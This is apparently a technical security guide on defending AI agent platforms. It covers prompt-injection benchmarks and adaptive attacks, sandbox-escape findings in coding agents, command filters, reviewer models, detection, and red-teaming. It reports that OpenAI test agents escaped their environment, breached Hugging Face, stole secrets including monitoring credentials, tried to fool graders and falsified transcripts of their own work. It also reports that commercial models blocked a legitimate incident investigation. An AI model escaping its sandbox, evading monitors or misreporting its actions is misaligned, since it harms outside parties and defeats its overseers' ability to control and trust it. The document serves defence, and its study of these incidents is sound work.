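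One of the 12 defences, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. As few as 1% of a benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded against it, compared with more than 95% of attacks tailored to it. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four classifiers and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notices, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of harmless text. Combining several classifiers did not solve the problem.

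The gap arises because developers already know the existing attacks when they build a defence, and sometimes train it on them, so a good score shows only that it stops those attacks. The study's automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time on a subset of the scenarios, but the human contestants did better, collectively breaking every one.

Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how many resources that would take. Their results therefore don't show the resources an attack requires, which is the information a threat model needs about a friction control.

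Models have become much harder to hijack since then. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of the attacks that people wrote in a public competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tests whether this low rate means the problem is solved. In each of its 100 scenarios, an agent has an ordinary task, such as booking a tutor, and text in a tool's reply tries to make it do something unrelated, such as recording a blood pressure reading. Sixteen attacking agents share notes and get up to 320 tries between them.

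Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, withstood the attack in 66 of the 100 scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 10, and three open-weight models each withstood it in one. Over the first 150 tries, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the attack in 87 scenarios when the attacking agents also ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but it withstood every attack when they ran on any of three older Gemini models. A company that tested it only with one of those older models would have missed its weaknesses.

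The attackers' goals were harmless, so a model's reluctance to cause damage didn't protect it as it might in a real attack. The researchers also switched off the separate filters that surround Gemini in Google's products. In a small test against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with those filters on, adaptive attacks succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 tries.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks than Nasr and colleagues did. On one small open model, the highest success rate, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8% when the attacks were adaptive.

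A score of zero can also mean that the attack never got started. *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injection, tested its defence with a published adaptive attack, but in most set-ups the attack never had even a partial success to learn from. The paper leaves the runs out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A team that sees a vendor report 0% should ask whether the attack has ever worked on anything.

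One of the best recent scores belongs to the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in this mode and none succeeded, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent reviewer. But Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks to Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test, and did not adapt them to the products it tested. The result is therefore good evidence about how auto mode handles attacks that criminals reuse, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an attacker who practises on a private copy of Claude Code.

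*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models under nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary program code checked each answer before delivering it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a check can be exact when the developer knows which secret to look for, but hostile code has no fixed form to search for.

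### Reading a command before it runs

Some products use a command's name to decide whether it needs approval. OpenAI's Codex let certain commands run without approval because they appeared only to read data. One was a Git command for viewing past changes. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, a series from the security company Pillar Security, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) showed that running this command with certain options could lead to code execution. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug.

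NVIDIA argues that inspecting the code more closely won't solve the problem, because an attacker can use any combination of permitted functions that the filter's developer failed to foresee. After NVIDIA's testers got past PandasAI's filter, the maintainers added a check by a language model, which NVIDIA expects attackers to get past too. They also released an optional extension that runs the code in a container, which doesn't depend on recognising the attack. NVIDIA still recommends filtering as an extra layer.

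*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful filters for shell commands. It first rewrites each command into a standard form, which undoes simple disguises. It then scores the command's structure, its likely effect, the files it touches and any match with 139 known risky patterns. CARE allows commands with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and a language model can decide the cases in between. On 549 test commands, it blocked 75.9% of the dangerous ones and 0.9% of the safe ones, and took 2.3 milliseconds on average.

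Liu and colleagues also ran 600 commands that a model had written with harmful intent. With no check, 74.8% of them succeeded inside a test container. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced that to 37.3%, but adding the language model raised it to 52.5%, because the language model approved some commands that the rules had flagged.

The researchers describe CARE as "a complementary pre-execution defense rather than a replacement for sandboxing". They calculate that if 1% of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would stop 76, miss 24 and block about 90 harmless ones. Hostile programs would be far rarer at the data-analysis company, which by the earlier estimate would have one hijacked run every five days. A filter with the same error rates would miss about a quarter of those and block about 180 harmless runs a day, almost twice as many as the package restrictions do.

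A filter can also parse a command correctly without being able to determine what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a standard command for deleting temporary build files. Each project's instructions define which files it deletes, so the same command clears the temporary files in one project and destroys the source code in another.

One study tested approval systems on 102 coding tasks in which a tool requested by the user secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

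| What checked the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | None |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that read the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| CAPER | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER, the researchers' own system, first runs each command in a container with no network access, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the model objects, CAPER restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. The model that had only the conversation prevented most of the harm by refusing most things, including the harmless counterparts. The researchers used one of OpenAI's models as the reviewer for Auto mode, and Auto mode might have done better with Anthropic's.

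CAPER checks a single run of the code, so a program that behaves differently on a later run could get past it. Neither of the researchers' benchmarks included an attacker who adapts, so a cautious team would treat the 7.8% as a best case.

The data-analysis company already runs each program in a disposable microVM with narrow permissions, which provides most of what makes CAPER work. It gains little from predicting what the program will do, and more from checking the report before anything else opens it.

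### People and models as reviewers

People are poor at catching dangerous commands when they approve commands one at a time. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent, and during each session one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands.

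Testers working on someone else's code had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests to run something but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. That suggests people should review a few decisions whose consequences they can understand. At the data-analysis company, spending a minute on each of the day's 20,000 programs would take 333 hours, and most customers can't read Python. It is more useful to ask them, in plain words, about rare choices such as whether to send their clients' names to a particular website.

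In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the reviewing model reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and pages the agent has read. An attacker's text therefore can't reach it directly, and a hijacked agent can't use explanations to persuade it. In an early test, it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, though with so few actions the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later helped Anthropic cut the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

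The reviewer lets some dangerous actions through, so repeated tries raise the chance that one passes. Auto mode stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If each dangerous action independently has an 11% chance of passing, the share that got through in the study with testers, at least one of three tries passes about 30% of the time, and at least one of 20 about 90% of the time. A team that uses a reviewing model should set a low limit on blocked actions and lock the account once a run exceeds it.

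Including examples of what is and isn't allowed can also help models apply written rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) reports a test of 23 models that checked agents' actions against such rules. With examples, every model caught more violations, by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model took about 120 milliseconds per check and cost $0.46 per thousand checks, which would be about $9 a day for the data-analysis company. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools, and the test used invented actions with no attacker trying to get past the rules.

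After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI ran Codex's reviewing model over a selection of the recorded sessions. In these preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI also measured how often its models tried to compromise systems outside their task during ExploitGym. With Codex's production software and instructions, the rate was less than 1% of the rate with the sparse instructions that researchers normally use.

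The replay can't show how the agents would have responded to a refusal. Nobody blocked them during the recorded sessions, and these agents found another way out within two days of OpenAI's repair to the package mirror. OpenAI also already knew that these sessions were bad, so the test doesn't measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary work or show what the reviewer would miss in an undiscovered incident. Catching "most" actions may not be enough either, if an action the reviewer missed opened the way out.

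A live reviewer may also become a target. During the same evaluations, models sometimes wrote output meant to fool the automatic grader. OpenAI saw no case of this altering the logs its monitors read.

The result for the production instructions is encouraging for cases where a model goes too far while doing its job, but it provides little evidence about a hostile customer, who can write the code without asking the model.

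### Files that trusted programs act on

Auto mode doesn't review changes to files inside the project, because a developer can inspect them later. That saves time, but some project files are instructions that other programs carry out, and those programs may run outside the sandbox.

In four of the seven findings in Pillar's July series, the agent wrote a file only where its sandbox allowed. A trusted program on the developer's computer then found the file and acted on it with the developer's full access.

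| Product | What the agent could write | What acted on it | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The program that runs a project's Python code | The editor's Python extension | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings in a place the sandbox's rules missed | The editor's Git extension | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | A hook, meaning a command that runs at a set moment | Cursor itself | Fixed in version 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
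| Antigravity | A task file for the code editor | The editor's task runner | Google lowered the severity |

The other three were the Codex command list, a Docker socket that Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach, and a sandbox profile for Antigravity, Google's coding agent, that allowed everything it did not forbid. Vendors fixed the first two.

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but judged the flaws difficult to exploit. For the sandbox profile, it said an attacker would first have to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That is a real obstacle when developers work only on their own code, but a much smaller one when people use agents to examine strangers' repositories, as in the AI Now Institute's tests. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either flaw. Pillar sells software that watches for this kind of handover, so it has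 a reason to stress the danger, but the fixes in Cursor confirm that this class of flaw exists.

The weakness is older than AI agents. In 2022, Microsoft described how a file written from inside the Office for Mac sandbox could make the operating system start a program outside it when the user next signed in. Microsoft's fix blocked writes to that folder and to others with similar effects. The report also prompted Microsoft's researchers to look for other escapes. A list of protected folders can become incomplete, as a list of forbidden commands can, because every new tool may add another file that needs protection.

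For a coding agent, it is safer to list the source folders it may write to, and make everything else in the project read-only, than to list the files it may not change. Some source folders still contain build scripts and tests that the developer will run, so those should run inside the sandbox too. If the agent needs to change a settings file, a person should read that change before opening the project in an editor outside the sandbox. People review rare, specific changes like this better than a stream of commands.

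### The report and the preview service

The data-analysis company has the same problem with its reports, as Hugging Face did with uploaded datasets.

The team first lists every program that reads anything a run produces, including programs that open files automatically and the components inside them. One such component is Ghostscript, which many Linux servers use to convert PDFs and images. The Hacker News' *Sandbox Escape* (2026) reports that a crafted file could escape Ghostscript's own sandbox and run commands on the server (CVE-2026-125396). In November the security firm pwn.ai demonstrated this through ordinary upload, preview and print features in about ten common applications, some of whose developers may not have known that Ghostscript was there. A fix is now available.

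For each program on the list, the team can remove the file's active content, open the file in a second sandbox, or stop the run from writing it.

| What reads the run's output | What a hostile run could attempt | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Preview service | Exploit a flaw in whatever converts the file | A second microVM for each report |
| Staff browsers | Run a script as the logged-in employee | A plain image, on a separate web domain |
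| The customer's spreadsheet program | Run a macro or a harmful formula | A new file built from plain values |
| Backup, search and virus-scanning tools | Exploit their file converters | Store the file without opening it, or open it in the second microVM |
| The preview service's settings and templates | Replace them with its own | Read-only storage, with file names chosen by the orchestrator |

The best way to remove active content from a spreadsheet is to rebuild the file. The run can return only text, numbers and a simple description of each chart, in a format with a fixed set of fields. The company's own program rejects any output with an unexpected field, then builds the spreadsheet, storing every value as plain data. If the company instead tried to delete macros and scripts from a finished spreadsheet, it would have to recognise every form they can take, which is a blocklist again.

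Some customers will want a finished PDF or an unusual chart that this format can't describe. For those, the second microVM opens the file and turns each page into a grid of 1,000 by 1,400 pixels. The microVM has no network connection, no credentials and no other customer's report, and the company destroys it afterwards. At three bytes per pixel, each page is exactly 4.2 million bytes. The preview service discards anything of another size and never has to interpret the original file. An attacker who exploits the converter gains control only of a microVM that contains the attacker's own report and can return only a picture.

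Converting the reports takes little computing capacity. If each of 20,000 reports a day took five seconds, and all the work fell within eight hours, three or four microVMs would be busy at a time. Customers lose interactive charts and live formulas, but the company can restore the most useful formulas, such as totals, by having its own program write them from a short approved list.

Checking commands before they run and files afterwards does not verify that the report is true. A hijacked run can still return false figures or a page that looks like the company's login screen. The preview should therefore show every report inside a frame that labels it as customer content. If employees use an AI assistant to summarise reports, it will read whatever text the run put there, including instructions. The assistant needs the same limits as the data-analysis agent, with access to one report at a time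 and no way to send anything out.

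## Detecting an intrusion in time to stop it

The data-analysis company's attacker profile allows for an occasional zero-day, so one of the company's barriers will probably fail at some point. The damage will then depend on how soon the company notices the intrusion and stops the run.

### What freshly written code still has to do

Much security software looks for signatures, which are patterns from previously analysed attacks. A signature may be the fingerprint of a malicious file, a sequence of commands or the address of an attacker's server. Signatures are useful only if attackers reuse their tools. Clark points out that prepared scripts repeat the same command order, and even the same typing mistakes, from one victim to the next. An agent writes its commands for the system it finds, so it leaves different traces each time.

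The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went through tools quickly. SC Media's sponsored article *Dead drops in public* catalogues 544 files that the agents left in two public repositories in under nine hours, including tools from dozens of separately named families and four programs for controlling machines remotely. Blocking suspicious addresses would have helped little, because the agents passed instructions and stolen data through well-known public services, which, as noze notes, have excellent reputations.

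Whatever form the code takes, the attacker still needs a path, a credential or a flaw to get out of the sandbox. Looking for one usually involves actions that an ordinary analysis never performs. A program that adds up sales figures does not need to search the disk for keys, query a cloud identity service for its account's permissions, try one network port after another or contact the administration page of an internal service.

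Elastic drew up a similar list of alarms from the Hugging Face intrusion. It covers data-processing programs that start a command shell, programs that collect credentials, later use of those credentials, and new programs that contact unusual destinations. Elastic recommends keeping these alarms on even for software the owner has approved, such as a coding agent. Elastic sells detection products, but says its rules may miss agents built specifically to evade them.

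Whether a behavioural rule catches an intrusion also depends on what it counts. In the marimo intrusion, the attacker sent AWS 12 requests for a stored secret within 22 seconds, from 11 network addresses. A rule that counts addresses per credential would have raised an alarm within seconds, whereas counting requests per address would have detected almost nothing.

The earlier restrictions make such rules easier to write. The data-analysis runs may contact only the warehouse, so an attempt to reach any other address is unusual by definition. The same rule would be useless on a developer's laptop, which contacts many addresses in a normal day.

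Behavioural detection can't catch harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a hijacked run copying rows from tables it is allowed to read and concealing them in its report. Only the limits on the run's token keep that loss small.

### The alerts of June and July 2026

OpenAI's monitoring did detect its test agents. The kinds of behaviour just described triggered two of the three alerts in its report, and all three alerts came on a weekend.

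| Alert | What raised it | What responders did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | Port scanning inside the research network | Traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | Agents ran their own code on the package mirror from 29 June |
| Sunday 5 July | Trouble at the mirror, which had failed under the agents' activity | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it | Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet on 8 July |
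| Sunday 19 July | Unusual calls to a cloud identity service | Began stopping the runs 5 hours 34 minutes later | Agents had already taken control of a host machine |

On 27 June the responders knew that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a route through the network, but the on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop. The responders traced the scan to a test, but that test was already out of bounds. A company that runs attack tests every day can dismiss almost any alarm like this as part of a test.

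On 5 July the responders found an unauthorised administrator account and treated the event as a serious compromise, but the incident response leaders did not recognise the significance of the agents' message board. OpenAI describes no further alert until 19 July, although its network controls blocked an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet on 9 July. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between the 5 July discovery and the 19 July alert.

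The 19 July alert came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had stolen credentials and used them to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. They controlled the host at 15:59, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after its security team had cut the agents' network access. That was about 58 hours after one of the company's servers first leaked private files and 46 hours after the agents' first command there. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible.

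The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's mirror in its own evidence. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) says a favourite detail is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility by asking Hugging Face to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled.

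Hugging Face and OpenAI each noticed the activity independently, but Hugging Face stopped the agents only after they had copied the files they came for. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Cardiet (2026), who works for the security company Vectra AI, argues in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* that detection worked because the companies made these discoveries independently.

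### Combining weak signals

Hugging Face says it first noticed the attack through language models that sort its security records, separating real signals from daily noise. The connection between several signals, rather than any single one, revealed the intrusion.

Suppose that 1% of harmless runs search for key files and that, independently, 1% try to reach a forbidden address. Each signal alone would produce 200 false alarms a day at the data-analysis company, while requiring both would produce two. If 80% of hijacked runs do each of these things, also independently, requiring both would still catch 64% of them. In practice, false alarms would fall by less, because one careless program may do both.

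An ordinary detection rule can combine only the signals its author thought to pair. A language model can also connect records that nobody expected to be related, such as an unusual program on one server and a new use of that server's identity elsewhere.

Hugging Face gave a less favourable account of its own system in its later timeline. According to noze, the company wrote that several security tools produced signals, but nothing connected them or raised their priority enough while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

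A language model that reads security records also reads text the attacker chose, which could include a claim that the activity is an authorised test. The model should therefore be able to raise an alarm's priority but never to lower it or close the case.

To investigate the attack, Hugging Face needed language models to work through the recorded events, but the commercial ones it tried first blocked the work. Their safety filters could not tell an investigator submitting real attack commands from an attacker. According to noze, the commercial models were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the evidence from leaving the company.

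The model helped the investigators unscramble data that the agents had disguised, which revealed four times as many stolen secrets as a simple search of the logs had found. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Cardiet's figure of about an hour doesn't come from Hugging Face's disclosure.

The SANS Internet Storm Center likewise warns against assuming that response tools will work on real attack material. The data-analysis company should choose an open-weight model now and test it on records of an old attack. If it can't afford the hardware, it can ask a commercial vendor in advance for access with fewer restrictions. Cardiet reports that OpenAI gave Hugging Face such access, but only after the incident.

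### The time comparison

A defence stops an attack only if detecting and responding to it takes less time than the attacker needs to reach the goal. Under its new process, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. It expects teams paged by an alarm to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A full response can therefore take up to an hour.

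The table compares that hour with attacks from 2026. The time for Hugging Face's server comes from noze.

| Attack | From | To | Time available | Result of a one-hour response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11 July | First command on a server | Control of the machine beneath it | 3 h 46 min | In time |
| OpenAI, 19 July | The alert | Control of a host | 3 h 56 min | In time |
| Marimo, 10 May | Search for credentials | Last command copying tables | 68 min 9 s | In time by 8 minutes |
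| Marimo, 10 May | First use of a stolen credential | Last command copying tables | 5 min 52 s | 54 minutes late |

The third result was luck, since the attacker paused for most of that hour.

The new process would have been quick enough for OpenAI's July incidents if the first signs had raised an alarm and the responders had decided to stop. Its most important change is that staff now need proof that an alarm is false to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alarm.

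OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and says this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But a model can act on a plan it never writes down, so a run can be unsafe even if its written reasoning looks harmless.

A run at the data-analysis company lasts about two minutes, too short for a person to respond. An automatic monitor will also be too late if it receives logs in five-minute batches. The company can sort its responses by how quickly each kind of harm can happen.

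| What the attacker is doing | Time it may take | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing a run's own permissions | Seconds | Automatic: suspend the run and refuse its warehouse queries |
| Moving from a run to its host | Minutes | Automatic: disconnect the host and send it no more work |
| Using a credential stolen from a supporting service | Minutes | Automatic: cancel the credential |
| Spreading through several services | Hours | A person within 30 minutes, or an automatic stop if nobody answers |

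People still decide how to rebuild systems, what to tell customers and when to restart, because a few more minutes make little difference to those decisions.

### Twenty false alarms a day

With 20,000 runs a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 20 false alarms daily. At the earlier estimate of one hijacked run every five days, that is about 100 false alarms for each real one, even if the monitor catches every hijacked run.

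Investigating them all at half an hour each would take ten hours a day. The staff would also get used to finding nothing, as the testers in Anthropic's approval study did.

Automatic suspension takes much less staff time, because a person needs to look only at the strongest alarms and a sample of the rest. Twenty suspended runs a day would affect each customer about once every 100 days, a fifth as often as failures caused by the package restrictions. The platform can apologise and offer to run the question again in a fresh microVM.

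To keep the rate at 0.1%, the company has to be selective about which signals suspend a run. The model may write a harmless program that tries to download exchange rates. If 1% of programs do something similar, treating every refused connection as an attack would suspend 200 runs a day. The firewall should refuse and record those connections without suspending the run. Attempts to reach the cloud's metadata service or scan a range of internal addresses almost never have an innocent explanation, so a single attempt is enough to suspend the run.

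Repeated alarms justify a stronger response. If the company pauses an account after three suspensions in one day, and false alarms are independent, it would wrongly pause one of its 2,000 customers about once in 11 years. In practice, false alarms will cluster, because a customer who asks an unusual question often asks it again. A supplier could also deliberately get a customer's account paused by sending a file that sets off alarms. The company should therefore first pause runs that use the same file, and pause the account only when the alarms involve several files.

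### Logs and planted credentials

Monitoring depends on records the attacker can't change. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own work because they believed a grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated were false in places, though only on a small scale. In some cases an agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another.

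This may be consistent with OpenAI's finding that its monitors' logs stayed intact, since an intact log can still contain a misleading transcript. Either way, the company needs a record of the agent's actions besides the agent's own account.

The data-analysis company should record events outside the microVM. The host can log each attempted connection, the credential broker can log each warehouse query, and the issuing service can log each token it issues. A sensor inside the microVM can record more detail, such as which files a program opens, but an attacker who becomes root there can switch it off or make it send false reports. The host should suspend the run if the sensor stops reporting.

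All of these records should go to a separate store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones. The store needs its own administrator account, and its credentials must be kept apart from the other services' secrets, where OpenAI's agents found the credentials for monitoring sensors. Hugging Face was fortunate that its team could recover logs from the machine the agents had borrowed, since part of its reconstruction relied on them, according to the summary that Schneier quotes.

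The company can also plant fake credentials that no legitimate program uses. Each looks like a real key but gives no access, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. These alarms are almost never false, so they are suitable triggers for an automatic response. OpenAI lists tripwires based on deception among its planned additions.

Decoy credentials are more useful on the host, in the preview service and in the secrets store than in the sandbox. The new design leaves no real credentials in the sandbox, so an attacker who knows the design will ignore any found there. In the other places, real credentials also exist and the attacker can't easily tell them from decoys. For example, if Hugging Face had added 14 decoys to the stored object that exposed 136 keys, an intruder who tried ten keys at random would have had about a 64% chance of setting off an alarm. Decoys don't help against an intruder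 who already knows which key to use.

When an alarm goes off, the host should freeze the microVM instead of destroying it, disconnect it from the network and hold back its report. The frozen memory may contain the attacker's code even if the program has deleted it from disk. At 2 GB per run, the memory saved from a day's 20 false alarms would take up 40 GB, which the company can delete after a few days.

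### Stopping a whole class of workload

Suspending one run is not enough if the attacker has found a flaw that every run shares. The company then has to stop all the affected work at once, without first working out which runs are hostile.

OpenAI had difficulty stopping an intrusion in July. Its responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs on the evening of 19 July and blocked new ones by the next day. Early on 20 July, they also removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used as message boards. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but it then found another version of the model still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building a tool to stop tests across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

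A tool for stopping runs needs an accurate list of what is running. The data-analysis company's orchestrator should label each run with its customer, host, language model and microVM image. Staff can then stop one customer's runs, everything on a particular host, or every run that uses a faulty image.

The stop command shouldn't pass through the orchestrator alone, because an attacker may control the orchestrator. Each host should also accept the command from a separate administrator account, and the issuing service and the broker should each be able to refuse all new requests. Then, if the hosts don't respond, the runs at least lose access to the warehouse.

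The company can automate part of this. If the 20 false alarms a day all fall within eight working hours, they average 2.5 an hour. Ten in one hour would occur by chance about once in 450 working days, so the system could stop a class of runs when ten alarms in an hour share the same image. A new image that makes harmless programs look suspicious could also trigger the rule, but the company would want to go back to the previous image anyway.

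Any on-call engineer should be able to stop all code execution without asking permission. An unnecessary one-hour stop during working hours would delay about 2,500 runs, which is disruptive but recoverable. An engineer who expects blame for that will hesitate, so managers should accept such delays in advance. The company should practise the stop every month, measure how long it takes for the last run to end, and confirm that no new run can start.

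Restarting should need more than one person's approval, because a hasty restart can undo the repair, as OpenAI's did on 7 July. Before a restart, the company should be able to explain how the intrusion worked and show that the same behaviour, attempted through a different flaw, would now fail or raise an alarm.

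## Testing the controls and deciding what to release

The data-analysis company now has a design covering isolation, network access, credentials, output and alarms. The team has to try to break it to find out whether it works.

### Statements that a test can disprove

The claim "No run can read another customer's files" can be tested. A tester plants a file in one test customer's account, starts a run in another's and tries to read the file. If its contents turn up in the second account, the claim is false. "Customer data is secure" can't be tested this way, because nobody has said what result would contradict it.

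OpenAI calls such statements security invariants. Each one should include the attacker's starting position, because an invariant is much easier to maintain against an ordinary program than against code that is already root in its microVM.

| Statement | Test | Result that disproves it |
|---|---|---|
| No run can read another customer's files, even as root in its microVM | Give testers root in one microVM and plant a file in another account | The file's contents appear outside that account |
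| No run can contact anything except the warehouse | Try every kind of connection, with one of the two firewalls off | An outside server receives anything, even a DNS lookup |
| A run can query only the tables chosen for it | Ask the credential broker for other tables | Any row comes back |
| No report can run code in an employee's browser | Submit hostile files as reports | A script runs, or the page contacts an outside address |
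| Staff can stop every run within five minutes without the orchestrator | Switch off the orchestrator and give the stop command | A run is still active after five minutes |

Each planted file should contain a random value that exists nowhere else, so that a script can check the result by searching for that value. The team then doesn't rely on the testers' own account of what happened, which matters if the testers are AI agents.

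### A copy to attack and a budget

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend red-teaming controls (attacking them to find weaknesses) with both people and AI systems before deployment. They advise using AI systems only where an agent that goes out of scope couldn't harm critical systems.

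In Anthropic's three test incidents, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The models had been told that they were in an offline simulation.

The data-analysis company should therefore build a copy of its platform with invented customers, a separate cloud account and no credential that works on the live service. Before any agent starts, a person should confirm from inside the copy that it has no route out. In other respects the copy should match the live platform, with the same images, permissions and firewall rules. The team should list any differences, because the test results don't cover them.

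The testers need at least what the attacker profile allows: the design documents, $10,000 to spend on models, and models without safety filters. If they launch every attack from a customer's account and the microVM is sound, they may spend the whole budget on it and learn nothing about the controls behind it. They can avoid this by starting from an "assumed breach", a position inside the system that the owner gives them.

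Bennet (2026), in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*, describes tests at two critical infrastructure organisations that had asked for them. At the first, CISA's team took over workstations, raised its privileges and moved to other systems without the security staff noticing. At the second, the staff caught the initial intrusion. The testers then continued from an assumed breach, and the staff intercepted some of that activity too. Continuing the test let the second organisation check its internal defences as well as its outer ones.

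The data-analysis company could spend $10,000 on attacks from a customer's account and $2,000 on attacks from each of five inside positions: root in a microVM, control of a host, the package file server, the preview service and the orchestrator. A round would cost $20,000 plus the testers' time. Some of the testers should come from outside the company, because people who design a control tend to try the attacks they designed it for.

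The team also has to agree before the test what counts as a pass. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?*, another opinion piece, notes that one team may count an alert as a success while another requires investigation and containment. For the data-analysis company, a leaked marker is a failure even if an alarm sounded. The time from the leak to the alarm is a separate result.

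### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack disproves the statement, but a failed one shows only that these testers, with this model and this budget, found no way through this version of the system.

The value of that result depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if one existed. Let q again be the chance that the system has a flaw within the testers' reach, and p the chance that one try finds it. If n independent tries all fail, the chance that the flaw exists falls to q(1 - p)^n / (q(1 - p)^n + 1 - q). The table starts with q at 10%.

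| Failed tries | Flaw that 1 try in 20 would find | Flaw that 1 try in 200 would find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | Effectively zero | 0.07% |

A hundred failed attempts nearly rule out a flaw that is easy to find, but they are only weak evidence against one that is hard to find. The evidence is weaker if the agents keep repeating the same ideas, because the attempts aren't independent. The calculation also excludes flaws that the testers' model could never find, and a later model may find those.

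The team needs to check that the testing agents can find flaws. It can plant a fault in a second copy of the system, such as a token that gives access to one extra table. If the same agents with the same budget miss the fault, their failure to break the real design is weak evidence that it is secure.

Tests of whether a model breaks out on its own initiative are weaker still. Six security agencies from five countries warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. They add that existing methods can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". A better test of the sandbox is to order the agent to attack it and see how far it gets.

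### When to repeat the tests

OpenAI concluded from the July incident that nobody can establish an invariant once and rely on it. Gaps appear when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks, or when an engineer changes a system without realising that the change affects security. OpenAI wants AI agents to try to break its invariants continuously. In its August report, it said this work was under way and the first assessments were going through its existing red-team process.

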